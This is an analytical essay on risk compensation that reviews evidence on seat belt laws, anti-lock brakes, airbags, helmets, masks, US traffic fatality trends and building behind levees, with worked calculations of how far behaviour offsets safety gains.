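In a 2003 study, Cohen and Einav collected surveys of belt use in American states from 1983 to 1997. They first compared each state with itself over time, after allowing for changes common to all states. This removes lasting differences between states, such as climate, but not changes in danger within a state. They then replaced actual belt use with the part predicted by the laws. If legislators pass belt laws for reasons unrelated to recent changes in road danger, this part of belt use is not a response to danger, and any accompanying change in deaths should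 be the effect of belts.

The results below come from the version of their model that measures percentage changes.

| Method | Change in occupant deaths when belt use rises by 10% | Change in non-occupant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing all states and years | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Comparing each state with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| The same, using only the belt use explained by laws | −1.3% | −0.4% (not statistically significant) |

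The first row appears to confirm compensation, but it also implies that belts make their wearers less safe. Both signs reverse in the second row. The third row, which Cohen and Einav trust most, shows the largest reduction in occupant deaths and no clear effect on anyone else.

Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of compensation. That conclusion is fair, but their test is not very precise. About 35,000 occupants and 5,000 non-occupants died on American roads each year, and a small change is hard to detect among so few non-occupant deaths. They also had no data on how many people walked or cycled, or how far. In another version of their model, which measures absolute changes, about one extra non-occupant died for every seven lives that belts saved inside cars. The margin of error runs from one non-occupant saved to three killed for every seven lives saved inside cars.

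The method also assumes that belt laws affect deaths only by changing belt use. Cohen and Einav found no link between the timing of laws and earlier trends in deaths, and they cite a history of the legislation that attributes the timing mostly to politics. But when they related deaths directly to the laws, non-occupant deaths were about 8% higher under primary enforcement in the percentage version of the analysis, though not in the absolute version. They suspect the increase came from an unexplained factor other than compensation. If so, something besides belt use changed when these laws came in, which makes the assumption doubtful.

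Cohen and Einav are more confident about the lives saved. In the absolute version, each additional percentage point of belt use saves 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives, depending on the version. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, expected 5,536. Compensation would be an obvious explanation for the gap if engineers had been right about how well belts work and every new wearer were an average driver.

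### Twenty-two more years of data

In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced Cohen and Einav's comparison of laws and deaths almost exactly, then extended it to 2019. In the added years, 21 states switched from secondary to primary enforcement.

They also used newer statistical methods. The standard method can use states that passed a law early as the comparison group for states that passed one later. If a law's effect grows over time, deaths in the early states are still changing because of it, which distorts the comparison. One of the newer methods compares states that passed a given type of law only with states that never passed that type.

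The estimated effect of primary laws was robust, with reductions of 5% to 9% in occupant deaths per mile. The estimate for secondary laws was not robust, falling from a reduction of about 4% with the standard method to less than 2% with the newer one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the main results, neither type of law had a significant effect on non-occupant deaths.

Anderson and colleagues also tracked the effect of primary laws year by year. Occupant deaths showed no unusual trend before a law, fell by about 5% in the year it took effect, and were 8% to 9% lower from the fourth year on. This pattern largely answers Evans and Graham's concern that compensation might take longer to appear. It is also hard to reconcile with risk homeostasis, which predicts that the gain will fade.

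Some results suggest compensation. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with larger populations, upgrades to primary enforcement were associated with significantly more non-occupant deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. For 1983 to 1997, the increase was about 14%. But only six jurisdictions upgraded in that period, and California had more people than the other five combined, so the figure may reflect something particular to California. When the data are extended to 2019, the standard method gives an increase of only about 3%, which is no longer statistically significant, although the newer method still gives about 9%. The 8% rise that puzzled Cohen and Einav remains about as large in the longer data but is also no longer statistically significant.

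### Drivers with and without a belt

Researchers have also looked for compensation by observing drivers directly. In Newfoundland, they recorded speeds and following distances before and after the province introduced its belt law, with Nova Scotia as a comparison, and found no sign of riskier driving.

Streff suspected that comparing groups could miss changes within each driver, so he tested individuals with and without a belt. He and his supervisor, Geller, published the experiment in 1988. Fifty-six students drove a go-kart around an oval clay track in two sets of 15 laps, with instructions to drive quickly but at a comfortable speed. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a belt in both sets, neither, only the first or only the second.

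In the first set, belted and unbelted students drove at about the same speed. All four groups were faster in the second set, but students who had just put on a belt sped up significantly more than those who had worn one throughout. Streff concluded that a belt makes people feel safer, and so drive faster, when they can compare wearing it with not wearing it. Many drivers can make that comparison when a new belt law takes effect.

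The result is weaker than it seems. The students who put on a belt for the second set had been the slowest group in the first and were still the slowest afterward, so some of their increase in speed may have been catching up. Those who took their belts off felt less safe but did not slow down. Two-thirds of the students said they had driven fast for excitement or fun, and they had little reason to fear serious injury in a go-kart with a safety rail on a fenced track.

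Janssen's 1994 study, *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, used ordinary cars on a Dutch freeway to investigate why the Netherlands' belt law had reduced deaths less than expected. People who did not normally wear a belt drove the route once with one and once without. Janssen had hoped to test habitual wearers the same way, but most refused to drive unbelted. Levelt (1992) reports the results in detail in *Beslissingsprocessen van verkeersdeelnemers*.

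The non-wearers averaged 111.1 km/h without a belt and 112.3 km/h with one. Some of them then promised to wear belts for a year and returned for three more tests. By the last test their speed no longer differed from the control group's, but they were following other cars more closely. Of their following gaps, 13.4% were shorter than half a second, up from 5.5%, compared with 6.7% in the control group.

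This is the best direct evidence that wearing a belt can change how people drive in traffic. But the groups were small, and all the drivers who changed their habits had been driving without a belt. Levelt agrees with Janssen that the results cannot be converted into a change in crash risk.

Janssen also ran laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly chose a driving speed on a computer. Driving slowly cost them money for lost time, while driving fast made a costly accident more likely. When he halved the chance of an accident and told them, they returned almost at once to their previous level of risk. When he did not tell them, they took about 200 choices to return to it. People can therefore cancel a safety gain completely. Levelt points out, however, that people trying to lose as little money as possible would have chosen similar speeds, so the result does not show that they had a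 fixed target for risk.

The experiment also gave people far more feedback than a seat belt does. Each choice represented a month of driving, and accidents were fairly frequent. A real driver may never have a crash in which her belt matters, but she can notice improved brakes every time she stops.

### The drivers who buckle up last

In Janssen's study, driving differed more between habitual wearers and non-wearers than it changed when people put on a belt. The two groups differed significantly on 21 of 39 measures of driving, while wearing a belt shifted 10 of the measures in a riskier direction. Similarly, *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed other cars more closely than belted drivers did.

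When a belt law passes, the more cautious non-wearers tend to buckle up first, while the riskiest drivers stay unbelted. Because of this effect, which researchers call selective recruitment, a law can save fewer lives than predicted even if nobody drives differently.

Suppose 80 of 100 drivers are careful and 20 are risky, and each risky driver is five times as likely to die in a crash. None of them wears a belt at first. A law then persuades 50 of the careful drivers, and a later campaign persuades all the risky ones. With a belt that cuts the risk of death by 45%, the results as a share of the original deaths are:

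| | Rise in belt use | Predicted fall in deaths | Actual fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law persuades 50 careful drivers | 50 points | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Campaign persuades 20 risky drivers | 20 points | 9% | 25% |

Someone who saw only the first row might blame careless driving for the 10-point shortfall, although every driver behaved as before. The second row shows a larger effect than expected, because the last people to buckle up have the most to gain. Cohen and Einav tested whether belts saved more lives per percentage point when belt use was already high and found no sign of it, so the real pattern is probably weaker than in this example.

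Selective recruitment also affects measurements of belt use. Observers in the state surveys generally counted belts in daylight on midweek days, when they would see few of the late-night drinkers who are most likely to crash. Observed belt use can therefore rise by 10 percentage points while belt use among drivers in fatal crashes rises by less. Cohen and Einav attribute the gap between their estimate and NHTSA's to this kind of difference, because NHTSA based its estimate on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes.

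### How much offset the belt evidence allows

A rough calculation can put limits on the offset. In states without a belt law, average belt use was about 30%, and a primary law added about 22 points. If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and new wearers are average drivers, occupant deaths should fall by 11.4%. Anderson and colleagues found a fall of 5% to 9%. Suppose that compensation explains the entire shortfall, and that it makes fatal crashes more frequent by the same percentage for people inside and outside cars. With 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 non-occupant deaths a year, the offset would be:

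| | Change in crashes and non-occupant deaths | Change in occupant deaths | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | none | −11.4% | 0% |
| Highest estimate of the law's effect | +2.8% | −9% | 25% |
| Lowest estimate of the law's effect | +7.3% | −5% | 65% |
| Full offset | +11.1% | −1.6% | 100% |

A full offset is very unlikely for primary belt laws. The strongest evidence against it is that occupant deaths fell, whereas a full offset would have left them almost unchanged. In Anderson and colleagues' main estimate, the margin of error for non-occupant deaths includes increases of up to about 13%, so non-occupant deaths alone could not rule out the last row.

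The figures of 25% and 65% are closer to upper limits than to best estimates, since selective recruitment probably explains part of the shortfall. If it explains the whole shortfall, the offset is zero, which would agree with Leonard Evans's judgment that f is close to 0 for belt laws. The freeway and go-kart experiments suggest that some drivers take a little more risk when they first put on a belt, so a small offset seems more likely than none. Even at 65%, a primary law would prevent about a third of the deaths that engineers expected it to.

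## Anti-lock brakes and the conditions under which people compensate

If compensation depends on what drivers can feel, it should be larger for better brakes than for seat belts. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) electronically keeps the wheels turning when hard braking would otherwise lock them. A car with locked front wheels slides straight on, even if the driver turns the steering wheel. With ABS, a driver can brake as hard as possible and still steer around an obstacle.

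*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes the US regulator's test-track trials, in which ABS almost always kept the car more stable and shortened stops in most maneuvers on most surfaces. The exception was loose gravel, where stopping distances rose by an average of 27%. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Leonard Evans cites a prediction, based on an analysis of German crashes, that fitting ABS to every car could cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

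Drivers may respond to ABS without knowing that they have it. Someone who brakes hard on snow with ordinary brakes may skid, and the fright makes her more careful next time. With ABS, the car probably stays under control. Evans suggests that she then concludes her driving was appropriate and approaches the next snowy road slightly faster.

A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. If ABS improved deceleration on a wet road by 10%, a driver could go 4.9% faster and still stop within the same distance. But in any crash where she did not brake, she would hit the obstacle with 10% more kinetic energy. She could therefore do more harm even if she crashed no more often.

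### The Munich taxis

The best-known test of compensation for ABS took place in Munich in the 1980s. Two German researchers, Aschenbrenner and Biehl, were testing risk homeostasis, which implies that ABS cannot lower the accident rate for long. Some of a taxi company's cars had ABS, and the rest were identical except for their conventional brakes. Most drivers received one type of car or the other at random. Studies of private cars lack this random assignment, and people who choose ABS may already drive differently.

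Wilde describes the results in his book *Target Risk*. The company's taxis had 747 accidents between 1981 and 1983. The taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers were at fault in somewhat fewer accidents but had clearly more accidents that were someone else's fault.

With only 747 accidents in total, the comparison is good evidence against a large reduction but little evidence about a small one. If both groups drove the same distance and ABS prevented 10% of accidents, the ABS taxis would still, by chance, have had at least as many accidents as the others about one time in 13.

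The researchers also put acceleration sensors in ten taxis of each type, without telling the drivers, and recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving. Extremely hard braking was more common in the taxis with ABS. This could mean that their drivers braked later, or that they had learned to trust the brakes in an emergency.

The hidden observers' ratings are harder to dismiss. The observers posed as passengers on 113 trips of 18 kilometers each and rated the driving without knowing which brakes the taxi had. Drivers with ABS took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately, looked less far ahead, merged less smoothly and caused more conflicts with other traffic. They also drove faster at one of the four points where the researchers compared speeds. All these differences were statistically significant. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying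 less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in some conditions.

The effect on total harm is less clear. According to Wilde, the brakes made no difference to the severity of accidents, which would mean that changes in driving offset roughly all of the safety benefit. Evans interprets the same study differently, saying that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. This suggests a net reduction in harm even though the number of crashes did not fall.

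The researchers then followed the fleet for another year, in which the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents fell sharply in both groups. There was no comparison fleet without the new rules, so something else may have contributed, but the fall fits Wilde's view that motives matter more than equipment. These drivers may also have compensated more than most because they drove all day and so learned quickly what the brakes could do, they had a reason to hurry, and until then the company had paid for the damage.

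### Following distances in Oslo and speeds in Ohio

In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo compared how drivers respond to the two devices. They expected drivers to compensate more for ABS, which helps prevent accidents, than for airbags, which reduce injuries. They filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport, measured how they were driven, and gave the drivers a questionnaire on arrival.

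Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead significantly more closely. Speed was unrelated to either device, possibly because dense traffic kept drivers from going as fast as they wanted. Drivers with ABS also changed lanes less and wore seat belts less often, but further analysis indicated that their backgrounds or other features of their cars might explain both differences. The Munich company had assigned the brakes at random, but nobody in Oslo had, so the shorter gaps could also partly reflect who drove which car. Still, the gaps are consistent with what the Munich observers saw, and if they were a response to ABS, a study of speed alone could miss it.

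The largest roadside study measured only speed. Mazzae and colleagues recorded 7,464 vehicles from overpasses on four divided highways in Ohio and used license plates to find out which had ABS. Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 mph and the others 69.5 mph. In a sample this large, a gap of 0.4 mph is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But newer cars went faster than older ones and presumably had ABS more often. After adjusting for model year, site and whether the road was wet, the researchers found no significant effect of brake type on speed.

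One part of the report is hard to reconcile with this. It also gives results of the same test for vehicles at or above each speed, and the p-values for brake type at 66 to 69 mph are between 0.001 and 0.011, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. The text nevertheless says none of these effects was significant.

Even if ABS caused the whole 0.4 mph gap, fatal crashes would rise by only about 2% under Nilsson's power model, in which they increase with the fourth power of average speed. The study is good evidence that ordinary drivers with ABS don't drive much faster on a fairly straight highway in daylight. Mazzae and colleagues conclude more broadly that drivers do not compensate for ABS in "real world" driving, but they had no data on following distance, two-lane country roads or night driving. They also acknowledge that drunk drivers or habitual risk-takers might compensate even if the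 average driver does not.

They have a better argument based on what drivers know. In the regulator's national telephone survey, many people did not know what ABS did, and 18% did not know whether their own vehicle had it. The regulator also ran a test-track experiment in which a Styrofoam car suddenly moved into the driver's path. Drivers pressed the pedal about equally hard with and without ABS, and on dry pavement 69% did not press hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels. A driver who never brakes that hard gets no feedback from ABS and has little to adapt to.

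Experience with ABS seems to affect whether drivers compensate for it. Smiley and Rochford (1991) explained the benefits of ABS to 40 people before they drove on a closed course, and let half of them practice emergency stops. Those who had practiced then drove faster than people with ordinary brakes, while those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster. Few private drivers get such practice, but taxi drivers probably come closer than most, which may be why the clearest signs of compensation come from taxi drivers in Munich and Oslo.

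### Risk that moved between types of crash

The first large studies of ABS and crashes on American roads relied on a sudden change at General Motors, where ABS was unavailable on seven models in the 1991 model year and standard on them in 1992. Evans compared the two model years using police records of crashes in five states.

Because the older cars had been on the road for longer, Evans compared the mix of crashes on wet and dry roads rather than crash totals. In Texas, 15.7% of the crashes involving the ABS cars happened on wet roads, against 20.0% for the same models without ABS, so the ratio of wet crashes to dry crashes was 26% lower with ABS. But the ratio was also about 10% lower for the 1992 cars of other makes, which had not changed their brakes in the same way. After correcting for this, Evans attributed an 18% reduction to ABS. For rear-end collisions, he estimated how much cars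 were on the road from how often they were hit in the side.

The five states together gave these results:

| Type of crash | Change with ABS (± one standard error) |
|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road, relative to dry roads | −10% ± 3 |
| Running into the vehicle ahead, wet road | −32% ± 8 |
| Being struck from behind, wet road | +30% ± 14 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, relative to other crashes | −22% ± 11 |
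| Rolling over, relative to other crashes | +39% ± 16 |

On dry roads, ABS had no clear effect on rear-end collisions. If ABS had no effect on any dry-road crashes, and a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads, it would reduce total crashes by only about 2%. The Munich study was far too small to detect a reduction that small.

The table shows risk moving from one type of crash to another. Compensation might explain this shift, but some of it could happen even if nobody drove differently. A car that stops sooner leaves the driver behind, who may not have ABS, less room to stop. A skidding car without ABS may hit a tree and stop there, while a driver who can still steer may miss the tree, leave the road at speed and roll over.

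Evans thinks that a small increase in speed also contributed, since the risk of rolling over rises steeply with speed. He had asked a few hundred people whether ABS changed how they drove. None said with confidence that it ever made them drive slower, and many said that it sometimes made them drive faster. He concluded that ABS must raise average speed, but not by how much. In Oregon, owners of the models with ABS had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other driving offenses, than owners of the same models without it. Evans warns against relying on this figure, because he could not correct it for the age of the cars and some drivers were probably in a different car when the police stopped them.

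Evans cites Canadian insurance data in which cars with ABS had 9% fewer claims but the average claim was 10% larger, so the total cost of claims was almost unchanged. Faster driving could explain the larger claims. But if ABS mainly prevented small bumps, the average claim would also be larger, even if none of the remaining crashes became worse.

### Compensation or misuse?

The findings on fatal crashes were the most worrying. In an early evaluation for the regulator, Kahane (1994) found that ABS reduced cars' involvement in fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads by 24% but increased fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road by 28%. Farmer and colleagues (1997) found more deaths among the occupants of cars with ABS and fewer among pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

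This is the opposite of the shift from drivers to pedestrians that Peltzman reported. It would be odd for compensation to leave occupants worse off than before while everyone else gained, so some of the increase in occupant deaths probably had another cause.

One possible explanation is that drivers misused the brakes. People who had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads may have kept doing so with ABS, which needs steady pressure. The pedal can also vibrate when the system is working, and the regulator's survey found that drivers often misinterpreted such signals and in some cases took their foot off the brake. Others may have turned the steering wheel too far, which has little effect when the wheels are locked but can take the car off the road with ABS.

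NHTSA examined this last possibility in a driving simulator in Iowa and on test tracks. Mazzae and colleagues found that drivers sometimes steered too much but rarely left the road as a result. On wet test-track pavement, ABS significantly reduced crashes. These results make oversteering a less likely explanation for the deaths, although drivers in such tests are sober, alert and not traveling at 80 mph on a dark road.

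Harless and Hoffer (2002), in *The antilock braking system anomaly*, found that the excess of occupant deaths was largely confined to drivers who had been drinking. They suggested that these drivers were the least able to use an unfamiliar brake correctly. But drunk drivers may also be the most likely to rely too much on better brakes, so the finding identifies which drivers were involved without fully separating misuse from compensation.

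If drivers were misusing ABS, the harm should shrink as they learn to use it, but if they were compensating, it should persist or grow as they discover what the brakes allow them to do. When Farmer (2001) added later years of crashes, the excess of occupant deaths had largely faded. The regulator's studies changed in the same direction. Mazzae and colleagues report that in the 2000 update, the only statistically significant increase in fatal crashes was in rollovers of light trucks and vans. This pattern fits misuse better than compensation, though the cars had also grown older and some had passed to new owners.

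*The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) analyzed crashes from 1995 to 2007. Cars with ABS had 13% fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and 12% fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 9% more fatal run-off-road crashes. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, but ABS reduced crashes of all severities by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans.

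If engineers were right to expect 10% to 15% fewer severe crashes, the feedback factor for fatal crashes is close to −1, as Wilde predicts. But this factor also reflects drivers misusing the brakes and steerable cars leaving the road instead of hitting something on it, so it does not prove that drivers returned to a fixed level of risk. The lasting 6% reduction in crashes is evidence that they did not.

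### Airbags and racing cars

Drivers hardly ever experience their airbags working, which makes airbags a useful comparison with anti-lock brakes. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995) concluded from insurance claims and police reports in Virginia that people in cars with airbags drove more aggressively. But Vrolix reports that Harless and Hoffer (2003) found weak or no evidence of compensation for devices that reduce injuries, and stronger evidence where studded snow tires, weather or lighting changed the chance of a crash. Lund and O'Neill had argued in 1986 that drivers respond to changes in the chance of a crash because they get immediate feedback from such changes.

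Such comparisons are difficult because buyers choose their cars. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, tried to solve this problem with data on individual drivers in Washington State. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and anti-lock brakes, so a simple comparison would attribute some of the effect of their caution to the devices. After adjusting for this difference, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

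That last step is an inference from a missing benefit. The same result could appear if the devices had modest effects that the data were too imprecise to show. Airbags are not meant to prevent collisions, so only the result for injuries bears on whether drivers compensated for them.

Racing avoids some of these difficulties because every crash is recorded and drivers do not choose the safety rules. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile safety regulation and the incentive to drive recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and found that drivers raced more recklessly as cars became safer to crash in. This agrees with the Formula One evidence.

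NASCAR does not fit well with the theory that drivers respond only to devices that prevent crashes, because much of what protects a racing driver works only after a crash has begun. Racing drivers crash often and watch others crash, so they know how much the protection helps. They can also win prize money by taking more risk. Whether people compensate may therefore depend on how well they know a device's benefit and what they can do with it, rather than on whether the device works before or after impact.

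### Hedlund's four conditions

The road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed a way to predict such differences in 2000. As Vrolix describes it, his "compensation index" has four parts:

- Visibility: people will probably not compensate for a measure that they do not easily notice.
- Effect: they will not compensate if it does not affect them, whether by changing how they perform, what they feel or how risky the activity seems.
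- Motivation: they will not compensate if they have no reason to behave differently.
- Control: they will not compensate if something else tightly controls their behavior.

Under these rules, all four conditions must hold for compensation to happen, but meeting them does not guarantee it. The index is therefore more useful for ruling out an offset than for predicting its size. It is also easy to apply after the fact, because if drivers do not respond, one can usually find a condition they did not meet.

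Vrolix also reports more specific predictions from Elvik. People should compensate more when the engineering effect is large, when they were already taking care because of the risk that the measure reduces, and when a crash would do little material damage. For example, drivers who have slowed down because a road is narrow are likely to speed up when it is widened. People who were taking more care beforehand can give up more of it.

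ABS meets the conditions only some of the time. Drivers notice it when they brake hard on snow, where it gives them better control and a reason to go faster. On a dry highway, most drivers do not feel it. In dense traffic around Oslo, drivers could not choose their speed but could still choose how closely to follow. The four conditions therefore fit the mixed evidence on ABS fairly well, provided they are applied to a device in a particular situation and not to the device in general. Drivers with ABS can also respond by making more trips. Evans heard comments such as "I would not have gone out if I did not have ABS."

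Electronic stability control, a later system that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, shows why it may matter whether drivers notice a safety system. It also prevents crashes, and Kahane and Dang expected it to prevent a large share of fatal ones in combination with ABS. Because it works without any action by the driver and only when she is about to lose control, most drivers have little chance to learn to offset its benefit by driving less carefully.

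Bicycle helmets and face masks make a fairer test, because most of the research on their wearers' behavior appeared after Hedlund had proposed his conditions. A rough rating of all four devices looks like this:

| Device | Do users notice it? | Does it affect them? | What could they gain by taking more risk? | Can they change their behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt | At first, then it becomes a habit | Little until a crash | Time, excitement | Yes |
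| Anti-lock brakes | Mainly in hard braking | Yes, on slippery roads | Time, trips in bad weather | Yes, less in dense traffic |
| Bicycle helmet | Usually | It may make them feel safer | Speed, usually with more effort | Yes, within their strength |
| Face mask | Yes | It may make them feel safer | Company, work, outings | Yes, unless rules prevent it |

From this table, one would expect little compensation for belts, somewhat more for anti-lock brakes, a modest amount for helmets and the most for masks.

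### Helmets and masks

The systematic review *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) covers 23 studies that tested whether helmets make cyclists take more risk. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists.

That count somewhat overstates the case against compensation because cautious people are more likely to wear helmets, just as they are more likely to wear seat belts. Experiments that compare the same cyclist with and without a helmet avoid this problem.

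In one of these, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had 35 volunteers ride 400 meters downhill, once with a helmet and once without. People who normally wore helmets felt less safe and rode more slowly without one. Those who did not normally wear helmets rode at the same speed either way. The first result looks like compensation, and riding downhill removed the effort that usually limits a cyclist's speed. But a helmet law puts helmets on people who did not wear them before, and that group did not change its speed. They might speed up after months of wearing one, as Janssen's new belt wearers gradually followed more closely, but a single ride could not show that.

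The evidence on whether people compensate for wearing masks depends on which precaution researchers measured. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, searched the systematic reviews of mask wearing and found six experiments, with about 2,000 households in total, that had also measured hand washing. People who received masks did not wash their hands less, and in two of the experiments they reported washing them more. The experiments took place before the pandemic and were not designed to test compensation.

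Studies of contact between people are less reassuring. *Risk compensation during COVID-19* (Luckman et al., 2021) used online experiments to ask people how close they would stand, sit or walk to a stranger. Participants chose shorter distances when either person wore a mask, though they were imagining these situations and might behave differently in real ones. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan et al., 2021) used location data from mobile devices and found that Americans spent less time at home after their states ordered them to wear masks. States also eased other restrictions in the same months, so it is difficult to tell how much of the extra time out was due to masks.

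Hedlund's conditions can explain this contrast if applied to each precaution separately. People gain very little by not washing their hands, but they want to sit closer to friends or go out for the evening. A single rating for masks would hide this difference, as would a study that measured only hand washing.

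## When safety brings more use: traffic, levees and the rebound effect

A driver may go out in the snow only because her car has anti-lock brakes. She may drive no worse than before, and each mile could be as safe as the engineers promised, but she drives more miles. Similarly, people may build more houses behind a flood wall that works as designed.

Suppose the failure rate falls by a factor of k and exposure grows by a factor of m. If people catch the same share of failures and each uncaught failure does the same harm, total harm changes by a factor of m/k.

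A logarithmic scale makes it easier to compare large improvements with small ones:

offset = ln m / ln k

The offset is 0 when use does not grow and 1 when use grows by the same factor as the failure rate falls. If the failure rate falls tenfold (k = 10), the offset is 0.60 for a fourfold rise in use and 1.08 for a twelvefold rise. An offset of 0.60 means that use rose by about 0.6% for each 1% fall in the failure rate.

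The earlier definition, the canceled share of the expected gain, gives 33% and 122% for the same two cases. The two measures match when there is no offset or a full one, but differ in between. The earlier one is better for measuring how much of the expected benefit people lost. The logarithmic one has the advantage of not depending on how many steps an improvement takes. If the failure rate halves twice and use grows by 41% each time, the logarithmic offset is 0.5 for each step and for both together. The earlier measure gives 41% for each step but 33% for both together.

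Either way, m should include only induced exposure. If m includes all growth in use, ln m / ln k only shows whether use grew faster than risk fell, whatever the reason.

### A century of American driving

The official American record, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), covers every year from 1900 to 2024. The last row below is an estimate from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

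| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1931 | 31,963 | 216 | 14.79 |
| 1941 | 38,142 | 334 | 11.43 |
| 1951 | 35,309 | 491 | 7.19 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 2,247 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 3,026 | 1.08 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 3,324 | 1.10 |

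Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile fell by 82%, but annual deaths quadrupled to the highest total on record. The rise was not steady, and deaths fell between 1941 and 1951. From 1961 to 1966, miles driven rose by 26% and deaths per mile by 12%, so deaths rose by 40%. Over the next six years, the first under the federal safety rules that Peltzman studied, deaths per mile fell by 20%, but Americans drove 36% more miles and deaths rose by 9%.

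After 1972 both figures fell, though not in every year. By 2014 the death rate was down another 75% and annual deaths were down 41%, even though Americans were driving 2.4 times as far. Deaths then rose to 43,230 in 2021 before falling again. Since 1976 the count has included only people who die within 30 days of a crash, which lowers the later totals a little.

| Period | Fall in deaths per mile (k) | Growth in miles (m) | Change in deaths (m/k) | Raw ratio (ln m / ln k) |
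|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–1972 | 5.5 | 22.9 | × 4.2 | 1.84 |
| 1972–2024 | 3.7 | 2.6 | × 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 1992–2024 | 1.47 | 1.47 | × 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, deaths per mile fell by about a third between 1992 and 2024, while the total number of deaths was almost exactly the same in both years. The apparent match with risk homeostasis depends heavily on the choice of years. Deaths reached 43,510 in 2005 and dropped to 32,479 in 2011, so a slightly different period would give a very different ratio.

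### Why safer cars did not cause most of the mileage

Safety almost certainly did not cause all the growth in driving, so the raw ratio of 1.84 overstates the offset. From 1921 to 1972 the number of registered vehicles rose more than elevenfold, from 10.5 million to 118.8 million, while the average distance per vehicle doubled, from about 5,200 miles a year to 10,600. Some people may have bought a car because cars had become less deadly, but rising incomes and a growing population are much more likely reasons for such a large increase in vehicles.

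Driving also grew in the early 1960s, when it was not getting safer, and shrank at times when it was getting safer. In 1974, after the oil shock, Americans drove 2.5% fewer miles than the year before, although the death rate fell by 14%. Between 2007 and 2009, during the financial crisis, miles driven again fell by 2.5%, while the death rate fell by 15%. These episodes suggest that fuel prices and incomes affect driving more than safety does. They do not show that safety has no effect, because some of the fall in the death rate may have come from people giving up their riskier trips.

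The number of licensed drivers can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on the offset since 1972. The number of drivers doubled by 2024, and the average distance per driver rose by 29%, from about 10,600 miles a year to 13,700. If greater safety caused all of that 29% increase, the offset would be 0.20, well below the raw ratio of 0.73. This limit assumes that safer cars did not persuade more people to get a license, and that distance per driver would not have fallen without the safety gains. The same calculation rules out much less for 1949 to 1972. It gives a limit of 0.83, because distance per driver rose by about half while the death rate fell by only 38%.

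Traffic can also affect the death rate, although the m/k rule treats the two as separate. In 2020, Americans drove 11% fewer miles but 7% more people died in crashes, possibly because emptier roads let drivers go faster. If so, congestion had been holding the death rate down, and some of the long fall in deaths per mile may have come from growing traffic rather than from better cars, roads or medical care.

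### Building behind levees

Levees are more likely than safer cars to induce exposure, because builders can see a levee and lenders and insurers can look it up on a map. Land that used to flood every few years becomes worth building on, and any flood large enough to get past the levee can then damage the new buildings. Geographers call this the levee effect and usually trace the idea to Gilbert White, who studied American flood plains in the 1940s.

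For a levee, exposure is the value of the property behind it. Suppose a flood plain has $100 million of buildings. Each year there is a 9% chance of a small flood that does $10 million of damage and a 1% chance of a large one that does $60 million, so the expected damage is $1.5 million a year. A levee that stops every small flood but no large one makes floods ten times rarer, but cuts expected damage only to $0.6 million. So k is 10 when measured by the number of floods but 2.5 when measured by damage, and the value of the buildings would need to grow only to $250 million to cancel the gain. For large floods alone, k is 1, so every additional building increases the damage they do.

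Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared the change in residential development in areas that got new levees with the change in areas without levees. They estimated that levees increased the rate of development by more than 50%. The effect weakened over time but was still present decades later.

Increasing the rate of building by 50% increases the number of buildings by much less than 50%. If a levee raises a district's growth from 2% to 3% a year, the district has 22% more buildings after 20 years than it would have had without the levee. In the invented flood plain, 22% more buildings would raise expected damage from $0.6 million to $0.73 million a year, a logarithmic offset of 0.21. The levee would still cut expected damage roughly in half, but a large flood would cost $73 million instead of $60 million.

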